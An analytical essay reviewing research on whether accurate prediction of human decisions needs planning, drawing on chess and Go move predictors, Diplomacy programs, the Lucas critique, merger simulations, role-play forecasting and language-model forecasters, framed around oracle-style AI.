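*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a network that predicts a human chess player's next move. It was trained on games from Lichess, a chess site that rates players by skill. The average rating was then 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000. Maia had nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from a different 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each band's test set had about 500,000 positions and excluded the first few moves of each game, which many players have memorised, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

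Ordinary chess programs look for the best move, so using one to predict human moves assumes that people play as well as the program does. On the same test, Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead, matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with search and learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. The Maia versions matched 51% to 53% for players near their own level.

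A planner that has never seen a human game can predict about two in five human moves, and imitation raises this to just over half. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time if there were 20 legal moves. The two methods often make the same prediction because the best move is often also the obvious one, such as recapturing a piece.

Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players' moves best when it searched deepest, and a version limited to depth 5 did worse than one limited to depth 1. In the guessing game, by contrast, one step of reasoning gave the best forecast. Cutting a chess program's search short evidently doesn't reproduce the ways people fall short of perfect play.

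Maia predicts without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had it search ten continuations before predicting a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and searching more made no difference. On this evidence, regularities seemed to be enough to predict chess moves.

### Keeping the search close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried again with the same Maia networks and got the opposite result. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a limited number of promising lines. It works as follows:

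1. The network gives each legal move a probability τ, its estimate of how likely a person is to play it.
2. The program picks a move to explore, picks a reply in the same way, and continues until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network estimates who will win from there.
3. For every move along that line, the program updates Q, the average result so far for the player who made it, and N, the number of times it has explored the move.
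4. After 50 rounds, the program predicts the move it has explored most often.

In the second step, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × τ × √(total of all N) / (N + 1).

Q favours moves that have worked out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves that people often play and the program has not yet explored much. The number c sets the balance between the two. The search reproduces the network's guess when c is huge and just looks for the best move when c is close to zero.

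Suppose the program has done 16 rounds on a position with three legal moves, and Q runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Move | τ | Q | N | Score if c = 2 | Score if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.94 | 2.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

With c at 2, the program explores B next because B has been winning more often. With c at 10, it goes back to A, which people play more.

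This is modelled planning, since the program compares moves by how well they serve the player it is predicting. Jacob and colleagues tested it on chess players at three levels and on professional players of the board game Go. Without search, the networks matched 51.1%, 52.4% and 53.2% of the chess moves and 57.8% of the Go moves. Search changed those figures by the following numbers of percentage points:

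| c | Chess, rated 1100 | Chess, rated 1500 | Chess, rated 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 1 | −1.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | −3.7 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The bottom row shows how search can make predictions worse. When the program gives too little weight to the moves people usually play, it predicts good moves that they don't make. The earlier test of Maia used the settings of a standard chess engine, which was built to win.

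The best gains are small, and slightly overstated because they are the best of five settings on the same test positions. The comparison across the chess columns is more informative. At every setting, search helped more, or hurt less, as the players got stronger, which is what the argument from planning implies.

Search improved predictions even more when a network was predicting the moves of players rated higher than those it had learned from. As people improve, their moves seem to change in roughly the way that search changes a weaker network's moves. A predictor trained only on mediocre players' games could therefore use search to estimate what better players would do.

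### Better networks and stronger players

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million games to predict people's moves and how long they would think about each one. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer. On 884,049 test positions, it matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. Search gave better predictions for players rated 2300 and above, which again fits the argument from planning. But a fixed amount of search also matched 55.9% of moves, so adjusting the amount to human thinking time didn't improve prediction.

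Search made a much larger difference when Allie played. Against people rated around 2500, it performed like a 2136-rated player without search, a 2318-rated player with a fixed amount of search, and a 2528-rated player when the amount varied. Varying the amount thus added almost 400 points over no search, though it barely affected average accuracy. This is probably because a few difficult moves decide most games between strong players, and those moves hardly affect an average over every move. If so, average accuracy may understate how much planning matters for the decisions that people most want to forecast.

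The best predictor on that set of positions now uses no search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the moves, with fewer than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Maia-3's predecessor, Maia-2, matched 52.0%. Part of the improvement came from also showing the network the previous seven positions, which may help because earlier moves reveal what a player is planning.

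Better networks have improved prediction by several points since 2020, while search has added around one point or less. But this comparison doesn't show how much search would add to Maia-3, and Maia-3 may have learned to look ahead internally.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added search to Maia-3 and tested the result on very strong players. Stockfish scores the sixteen moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, and a small extra network uses the scores to adjust those probabilities. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's scores and one without.

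Carlson measured prediction loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the move the person played. Stockfish's scores reduced this loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. A 9.6% reduction is equivalent to raising p from 50% to about 53%. Leela's scores gave similar results, though the reduction above 3000 was only 6.6%.

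The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra records of elite players did not make up for the lack of search. The scores helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. One would expect a player's own calculation to matter in such positions.

*Matilda* also reports much larger differences between the finished program and Maia-3, rising from under 1% for players rated below 2800 to 21.9% for those above 3000. These figures exaggerate how suddenly search becomes useful, because Stockfish had scored only a small fraction of the positions from the lower-rated group.

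A more serious problem is that many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess belong to programs or people who break the rules. These accounts supplied between 76% and 98% of the original data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed every account that Lichess had identified as one of these, but if some undetected cheats were copying an engine's moves, an engine's scores would predict their moves very well.

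In Go, search evidence reduced prediction loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The earlier games were played before superhuman Go programs existed, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on professionals having learned moves from such programs. For strong amateurs, the effect was about zero. *Matilda* supports the argument from planning in both chess and Go, but it is a preprint by a single researcher, and its chess test above a rating of 3000 used only 3,881 moves.

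*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), by contrast, found that search made predictions less accurate. Training the version of Maia-2 for players rated above 2000 on the games of particular people raised average accuracy by 0.5%, but adding tree search then cut it by 18.7%, probably because the search explored too widely. The search used a c of 1.5, which is within the range where Jacob and colleagues had seen gains for players rated 1900. Search therefore doesn't always help when the players are strong, and its benefits seem to depend heavily on the details of the program.

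Weaker players may be easier to predict by learning their habits. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, developed a way to model individuals from far fewer games, by starting from other players whose style is already known. *Matilda* can also store 32 numbers describing a player's style. Among club players, these helped more as skill fell, reducing prediction loss by 0.28% for ratings of 2250 to 2500 and by 1.39% for ratings of 1000 to 1250. (The benefit was also above 1% for the very strongest players, but there the numbers partly recorded how good the player was.)

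### Predicting other players in Diplomacy

Chess has two players with opposite goals who take turns. The board game Diplomacy is more like the dealings of firms and governments, because seven players compete for territory, all move at the same time, and need allies to make much progress.

Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues devised another method that stays close to human play. It treats each player as choosing a set of probabilities π for her possible actions to maximise

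expected reward − λ × D(π, τ).

Here τ is again the imitation network's forecast, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from usual human behaviour. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best probabilities are proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ),

where Q is the expected reward of the action.

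In the chess example with three moves, people usually play A, but B is better by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, B's weight relative to the other moves is multiplied by e, or about 2.7, so its probability rises from 30% to 54% and A's falls from 60% to 40%. With λ at 1, B's probability rises only to 32%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to nearly 100%.

In Diplomacy, the reward from an action depends on what the other players do. The program therefore calculates the probabilities of every player's actions, adjusts each player's probabilities in response to the others', and repeats this many times. The result approaches an equilibrium that takes the penalty into account.

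On 226 recorded games, this method with λ at 0.1 predicted human actions about as well as the imitation network did. Its accuracy relative to the network didn't improve with the players' skill, so these results don't support the argument from planning. The method did play better, scoring 1.4 times as much as the imitation network. But it looked only one turn ahead, and deeper planning might have improved its predictions.

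Programs that planned without enough human data predicted human actions much less accurately. Two programs trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human actions. Diplomacy players can cooperate in many ways, and a program that practises with copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't use.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) represents differences between players with a range of λ values. A player with a high λ follows human habits closely, while one with a low λ mostly looks for the best action. The program, Diplodocus, models its opponents as a mixture of these types but plays with a low λ itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating.

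Players in that tournament could not talk, but Cicero, a program built at Meta, also negotiates with people in writing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that a network first predicts what each player is likely to do, based on the map and the messages so far. A planning algorithm then adjusts these predictions according to how good each action is, and chooses Cicero's action in response. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

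Cicero's success shows that predictions made partly by planning can be good enough to act on. But Cicero also had to negotiate and choose its own moves well, so its success doesn't show that planning made the predictions more accurate.

Cicero also shows how easily a program can use such forecasts to pursue its own goal. It takes the actions its negotiating partner seems likely to choose or benefit from, selects the one that is best for Cicero, and writes a message based on that action. This is close to output selection, but it happens because the designers added a step for it. Nothing in Cicero suggests that the forecasting part would have started doing this by itself.

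### Looking for planning inside a network

All these experiments add search from outside the network. A network that predicts well without that search, such as Maia-3, might still compute a few moves ahead as information passes through its layers. Accuracy alone can't rule this out, so researchers have to examine the network's internal calculations.

Probing is one way to test what information a game-playing network contains. Researchers record the numbers inside the network as it processes many positions, then train a simple program to read something from them, such as the move a player will make two turns later. If the program works on new positions, the numbers contain that information. But the network may not be using it. The later move might be easy to guess from something else the network calculated.

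Researchers can test whether a chess network uses information about later moves by changing that information. Suppose a sacrifice works only because a rook can reach a certain square two moves later. Researchers replace the network's internal values for that square with values from a similar position where the rook can't get there, and leave everything else unchanged. If the network stops recommending the sacrifice, and equally large changes elsewhere have little effect, its recommendation probably depended on information about the later rook move.

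Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela. They switched off the program's external search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network, and found evidence that the network does look ahead in certain positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies a lot from position to position.

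However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits the network learned from its training data can override its look-ahead when it produces an answer.

Leela's training included a prediction task, so it is evidence about prediction even though Leela learned to win by playing itself and never studied human games. Leela's search chooses moves in these games, and the network learns to predict those choices. The improved network then guides further searches. Through this training, the network came to do some planning itself. But the search is far stronger and more consistent than any person, and it can supply as many examples as needed. Training a network to predict people, who often follow habits and make mistakes, may create much less pressure to look ahead.

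Monroe and colleagues separated the prediction task from the rest of Leela's training. They trained a new network to predict the moves and results in a fixed collection of games that an earlier version of Leela had played with search. Learning to predict this planner made the new network a strong player. Without any search, it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a rating of about 2370.

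This supports the step in the argument from planning that says an accurate predictor contains something that finds good actions. It gives less support to the final step, that the same component would work for any goal, because the new network has no input for a goal and learned everything from a planner whose goal was to win at chess.

Researchers have also found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Those networks were trained with rewards for solving puzzles, so planning directly helped them earn rewards. These findings show that a network can contain a planner, but not that training a network to predict would produce one.

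Language models are a closer case because they are first trained to predict human text. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Poets often do the same, and anticipating the rhyme would help a model predict their lines, so it is plausible that training on prediction produced the planning. But later training with rewards could also have produced or strengthened it. The model was also writing its own poem, and it might not use the same process to predict what someone else will do.

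A language model can also predict chess players' moves. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model not designed for chess, matched 53.7% of the human moves, while the original Maia networks matched 51.6%. These results don't show how GPT-3.5 made its predictions. A network may use many partial rules even when a task seems to require a general method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues that found this for arithmetic.

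The same uncertainty applies to Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues found that parts of it respond to familiar tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A fork is dangerous because of what can happen on the next move, so a network that recognises forks can seem to look ahead without working out a sequence of moves. Monroe and colleagues leave open how the network's components support planning.

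Applying the tests used on Leela to Maia-3 would give much more direct evidence about predicting people. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers could keep the same position and change only the rating. If the network looks ahead because strong players do, interfering with its information about later moves should change its forecast more for a player rated 2500 than for one rated 1100.

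## Forecasting how people respond to something new

Chess players meet new positions all the time, but the rules and the aim never change, so a network can learn from millions of earlier games. Firms and governments often want to predict responses to actions that have no such record, like a new kind of tax. The people affected will have to work out a response, perhaps for the first time. These cases are the hardest for the view that regularities are enough for prediction.

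In the two-firm example, the oracle learned from past prices that the rival charges 3 + 0.25 × (competitor's price), so it predicts that the rival will answer a price of 5 with 4.25. Those prices were all set when the rival's product cost nothing to make. If a new tax on an ingredient that only the rival uses adds 2 to the cost of each unit it sells, the rival earns (r − 2) × (12 − 2r + p), which is highest when r = (16 + p)/4. If the firm then cuts its price to 5, the rival's best reply is 5.25, but the oracle still predicts 4.25 because its formula has no term for costs.

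The firm would then earn 36.25, not the 31.25 that the oracle forecast. It earns 36 if both firms stay at 6, so a firm relying on the outdated line would reject a cut that would have raised its earnings slightly. The line still fits the old records, so checking it against more of them would not have revealed the problem.

### The Lucas critique

Economists associate this problem with Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas thought the models were good at short-term forecasting, but argued that using them to simulate a different policy could not, even in principle, give useful information about its effects. The models' equations described people's past behaviour, which depended partly on the policies they expected. A new policy would change that behaviour, so the equations would change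 too.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs 100, interest is 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. A year's use costs the firm the price it pays, plus interest, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. A 10% credit lowers the price to 90, but it also lowers the value of used machines for as long as buyers can get new ones at a discount. The table compares a permanent credit with one that lasts a single year and has a one in five chance of returning in any year when it is off.

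| Credit | Price paid | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never offered | 100 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent | 90 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Temporary, now on | 90 | 85.0 | 17.6 |
| Temporary, now off | 100 | 83.3 | 30.7 |

The permanent credit saves a firm 2.9 a year. Switching on the temporary credit saves it 13.1, about 4.5 times as much, because a firm that waits will miss the discount. In Lucas's model, the extra investment is proportional to this saving. The best study then available had treated every tax change as permanent, so its method would have badly underestimated what a temporary credit does. (Lucas expected that more realistic delays would shrink the ratio somewhat.)

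He did not think the models' good short-term record was a defence. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations when errors appeared, which let them keep up with slow changes in behaviour without understanding the cause. An oracle could earn a similar reputation on routine questions, but that would be weak evidence that its answer to "what happens if I do A" is right when nobody has done A.

The critique seems to favour modelled planning, since a predictor that works out the firm's best decision under each kind of credit gets both cases right. But the predictor also needs to know what the firm expects. The figure of 4.5 depends on firms believing that the credit will last one year and has a one in five chance of coming back. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what is coming, as with a stable rule that everyone understands.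 He thought that even better models could not forecast the response to arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

Lucas's remedy may not be enough. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the remedy is open to Lucas's own critique. Governments also make choices, and people who understand why a government might change its policy rule may have allowed for the change before it happens. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choice as well, so the predictor would also have to forecast the government's planning.

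### Solving the whole problem or part of it

In economics, a structural model describes what people want, can do and believe, and derives their behaviour from that. A reduced-form model, such as the line through past prices, relates behaviour directly to circumstances. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes one early response to Lucas, which was to keep the existing models of the economy but let people's expectations adjust to the new policy.

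Building a structural model takes less planning than one might think. If an economist knows the demand for the rival's product and assumes that it maximises profit, the rival's unit cost is

c = (4r − 12 − p)/2.

A rival that charges 5.25 when its competitor charges 5 must have a cost of (21 − 17)/2 = 2. The economist can work this out without comparing prices, because the rival has already found the best one. This shortcut works only for learning from decisions already made. To forecast how the rival will respond to a new tax, the economist has to find the best price under the new cost, by searching or by using a formula like (16 + p)/4.

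But many questions don't require the full structure. Economists call this Marschak's maxim, after Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas credits with anticipating some of his criticisms. Suppose the oracle's records include one town where transport costs once rose by 0.40 and the rival raised its price by 0.20. The rival evidently passes on half of any cost increase. Adding half of 2 to 4.25 gives the correct reply of 5.25. The oracle needs one more number than before and an earlier change of the right kind to learn it from, but no information about the rival's profits or customers.

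This works partly because demand is linear, so the rival responds to a large cost increase in the same proportion as to a small one. It also assumes that the rival decides only its price. When the firm charges 5 and the rival charges 5.25, the rival earns about 21.1. If the government also introduced an annual licence fee of 22, the rival would do better to close, but the pass-through rule would still predict a price of 5.25. A program that compared the rival's options would predict the closure only if someone had included closing among them.

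### Merger simulations against actual prices

Competition authorities have used structural forecasts for decades to decide whether to let firms merge. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Estimate how customers switch between products when prices change.
2. Assume a form of competition, usually that each firm sets its most profitable price given the others' prices. Use this to work back from observed prices to costs.
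3. Put the merging firms under one owner and calculate the new equilibrium.

Merger simulation computes what each firm would do to serve its goal in a market that doesn't exist yet. Economists can later compare the predicted prices with the ones the firms actually set, so it is a fairly direct test of whether calculating agents' best decisions gives good forecasts.

The simulation's forecast can be badly wrong if its assumption about competition is false, even when the calculation is correct. Suppose the original two firms have no costs and both charge 6 because each fears a price war. An economist who assumes that they are competing freely would infer that each has a unit cost of 3, and the simulation would then predict that a merger raises the price to 7.50. But a price of 6 already maximises the firms' combined profit, so the merger would not change it.

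*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters, 2006) compared simulated and actual fares for five airline mergers from the 1980s. Standard simulations did not generally forecast the new fares accurately, and departures from the assumed form of competition were an important reason. But a working-paper version, which covered six mergers, found that simulation could account for a large part of the price changes.

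Predictions in other cases have been more accurate. During an investigation of a merger between two painkiller sellers in Sweden, economists predicted that the firms would raise their prices by 34%. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) report in *Does Merger Simulation Work?* that they actually raised them by 42%, or 35% in relative terms. The merging firms were the only competitors in the largest part of that market, so their incentive to raise prices was unusually clear.

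The largest test so far covers 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) found that simulations typically predicted bigger price changes than the mergers produced. But the simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than either the usual presumptions about market structure or simpler approximations of a merger's effect. An authority deciding which mergers to investigate may care more about picking out those mergers than about predicting the exact size of each price increase.

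Some of the overprediction might arise because the sample includes only mergers that went ahead. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) reports that American authorities act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5% or 6%. If the authorities know things that the simulation leaves out, the mergers they allow will tend to be those for which it predicts too large a price increase. The method could therefore be more accurate for mergers in general than for this sample, but nobody can observe the prices that a blocked merger would have produced.

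Chiang and colleagues tried replacing the assumption about competition with a neural network. The network learned from airline data how fares vary with market shares and distance, without being told what the airlines were trying to maximise. To forecast a merger, a program then looked for fares that fitted both the network's pricing rule and customers' estimated behaviour. They tested this on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, in markets that went from three airlines to two:

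| | Standard simulation | Learned pricing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted fare increase | 6.66% | 2.16% |
| Median predicted fare increase | 1.45% | 2.05% |
| Mean squared error of predicted fares | 366 | 67 |

A comparison with unaffected markets put the actual increase at 2.92%. After taking square roots, the typical error was about $19 for the standard simulation and $8 for the learned rule. The standard simulation did worst where the third airline was tiny, because it treated the merged airline almost as a monopolist and predicted increases of up to 40%.

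This result favors using regularities, because the better forecast came from learning how airlines set fares instead of calculating their most profitable fares. But the method is more than a simple fit to past prices, and Chiang and colleagues expect a purely data-driven approach to predict poorly because it would ignore how prices and sales determine each other. The merger was also less novel than it sounds, since the data already contained many markets with two airlines. Chiang and colleagues recommend theory for mergers that would create a market unlike any in the records, where a learned rule has the least relevant data.

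Authorities seem to have become less keen on merger simulation. Andrews and Ormosi (2025) note in *Merger simulations in EU merger control* that its use in European merger cases has declined since the late 2010s.

### Letting people play the parties

Another way to predict what planners will do is to give other people their goals and have them negotiate. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested this on real disputes whose outcomes he knew, comparing three groups. Students read a disguised description of a conflict and chose the most likely outcome from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions, did the same. Other students took the roles of the parties and negotiated, and Green used the decision they reached as the forecast.

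One conflict was a confrontation in 1975 between Iraq and Syria, after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates and reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Another was a takeover battle between two American telephone companies. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
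| Sports pay plan | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| New sales channel | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment decision | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts, and combining the separate role-plays gave the right answer in seven. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had expected game theorists to do best, with median guesses of 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-play and 30% for novices. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the problem did no better than the others.

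*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested whether the students did well simply because they looked at the conflict from the parties' point of view. People were asked to think themselves into each party's position without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who played the roles were right 60% of the time.

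Imagining oneself in another's position is close to what Soares expected a predictor to do, and to what simulation theorists think people do every day. It was almost useless for predicting these conflicts. A single person has to guess the first party's offer, then the second party's reaction, then the reply to that, and an early mistake can make the later guesses wrong. Role-players instead respond to actual offers, and they may get annoyed or lose their nerve, as the original parties might have.

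It is unclear whether the role-players' success supports modelled planning. Each student pursued a party's goal, so the method includes planning on behalf of the people it predicts. But the game theorists also planned on the parties' behalf, presumably with more skill, and did half as well. The students' advantage seems to come from having several planners who interact and behave like ordinary people. An oracle could imitate this by running several simulated negotiators, though these studies can't show whether it would have the same advantage.

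Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and the forecasters worked from short descriptions. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers, and many spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast. A specialist who had followed the water dispute for years might have done much better than any of them.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Some forecasts fail because the records don't contain the answer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting. They assumed that the agent always picks the action it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it.

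The main example is an AI system that chooses treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment B cures both, while treatment A cures only one of them. Everyone then starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI system will choose.

The records show only what the treatments do for people whose blood pressure was already good, so B may not be the better choice, even though it seems the obvious one. The other three types may differ in some hidden way, such as their fitness. The AI system might believe that, with the new drug, B will cure two of those types and A none. It would then expect B to cure 80% of all patients and A 20%. Or it might believe that B will cure none of the three and A all of them, and so expect A to cure 80% of all patients and B 40%. Both beliefs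 fit everything the observer has seen.

Past behaviour becomes more informative when the new setting resembles a larger part of the old one. Let s be the share of patients who had good blood pressure before the new drug. B is certain to cure at least s of all patients, because it cured everyone in that group. A could at most cure half of that group and everyone else, which is s/2 + (1 − s). So the observer can rule out A only if

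s > s/2 + (1 − s),

which means that s must be more than two thirds. In the example it is 40%. If it were 80%, B would be sure to cure 80% of patients and A could cure no more than 60%.

Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is exact. Whenever it fails, some set of beliefs fits the records but would lead the agent to choose differently. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the possibilities. If the agent learns only that something will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

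These limits come from what the records contain, so they apply to every predictor, whether or not it plans internally. A planner can work out the best treatment given the AI system's beliefs, but it cannot supply those beliefs. The limits only rule out certainty. A forecaster who can't exclude a strange belief may still have good reason to consider it unlikely, and most useful forecasts rely on judgments of this kind.

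Bellot and colleagues also let the observer see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal. In practice the goal may be unknown too. Suppose the rival's managers earn a bonus that depends on revenue, not profit. As long as the product costs nothing to make, revenue and profit are the same, so an observer couldn't tell from past prices which one the managers care about. When the cost rises to 2, a rival that maximises profit responds to the cut to 5 by charging 5.25, but one that maximises revenue still charges 4.25. A predictor that planned perfectly for the wrong goal would be off by 1, the same error as the line that ignored costs.

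### Where AI forecasters go wrong

AI systems already forecast political and business decisions, and researchers have begun to examine their mistakes. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, including government policies, court cases and peace negotiations. The models could search stored web pages from before the outcomes were known. Each model received a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

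The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131. Liptay and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, also built a stronger forecaster using techniques such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. On the 1,367 questions where they could compare the two, their forecaster scored 0.119 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.130.

Expert human forecasters then examined the 130 Opus 4.6 forecasts that had turned out worst or that the stronger forecaster had beaten by the most. The experts still thought most of them were good, since unlikely things do happen, but they found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Where the model had misjudged the world and not just the forecasting task, it had usually misunderstood a leader's incentives or been wrong about whether a leader would carry out a stated plan.

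For example, one question was whether a Nigerian university union would call a national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. Opus 4.6 put the probability at 72%. The union suspended the warning strike, continued negotiating and signed an agreement in December that included a 40% pay increase.

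Opus 4.6 treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet again before deciding on a longer strike. The model noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger forecaster gave 30%. It noted that the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands, that the union usually allows the government several weeks after suspending a strike, and that universities close for Christmas. The progress on demands affected what the union stood to gain by striking, while the other two facts are regularities anyone could find in the records.

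Some forecasts made the opposite mistake and followed past frequencies too closely after something had disrupted the process that produced them. This is a small-scale version of the mistake described by the Lucas critique. In another case, Opus 4.6 gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would approve a recycling and reuse bill that had been scheduled repeatedly without a vote. The stronger forecaster gave 70%, and the bill passed. The experts classed Opus 4.6's forecast as a failure to understand the politicians' incentives.

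These cases suggest that the models would forecast better if they understood people's aims better, but they don't show that the models need more search. A system could learn from many past disputes that unions often don't carry out their threats, much as it could learn a rival's pricing rule. The written reasoning isn't enough to establish how the model reached its forecast, and 24 errors are too few to estimate how often better understanding or more search would help.

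Newer models are hard to compare on the same questions. Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, showed signs of having been trained on the answers. Live tournaments such as ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and the AI benchmarking series run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. But the world keeps changing while they run, so researchers can't repeat a forecast under the same conditions to find out why it went wrong.

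All of these AI forecasters do the kind of planning that Taylor described, in which a system decides what to think about. This differs from modelled planning. In the FutureSearch tests, a model had up to ten rounds in which to choose searches and pages to read, and it typically read between 5 and 20 pages in full. The value of this planning varied a lot between models. When Liptay and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prepared summary instead of letting it do its own research, its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while the other three models' scores changed by 0.005 or less. An oracle that worked only from prepared summaries could do without this kind of planning, but it would still have to judge whether the union meant to strike.

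## Whether "what happens if I do A" differs from "what should I do"

A government that asks whether a union will strike is usually preparing an offer, and a forecast of the union's response to each possible offer would give it much of what it needs to choose one. If forecasts can be used as advice this easily, an oracle that only predicts outcomes may not be much safer than one that also recommends actions.

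Suppose the rival in the pricing example always replies with its best price, and the firm asks what would happen at four prices of its own:

| Firm's price | Rival's reply | Firm's sales | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 9.75 | 29.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 32.00 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 27.00 |

The firm should charge 4. (If it also asked about prices in between, it would find that 4.29 earns slightly more.) Each question was descriptive, and the firm only had to pick the largest number in the last column. A player can turn forecasts of games between perfect players into good moves in the same way.

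But the firm did supply the goal. A firm that wanted to sell as many units as possible would get the same four answers and charge 3. The oracle doesn't need that goal to predict what each price leads to, and if it plans at all, it plans from the rival's position. An oracle that recommends a price also needs the firm's goal, which it may get wrong.

### Who thinks of the options

The firm also chose which prices to ask about. That was easy with one price to set, but a plan with 50 yes-or-no decisions has 2^50 versions (about 1.1 × 10^15). At a million forecasts a second, forecasting the results of all of them would take about 36 years. Someone has to come up with a short list of promising plans, and Yudkowsky argued in his objection to Karnofsky's loop that finding them is a large part of what makes planning hard.

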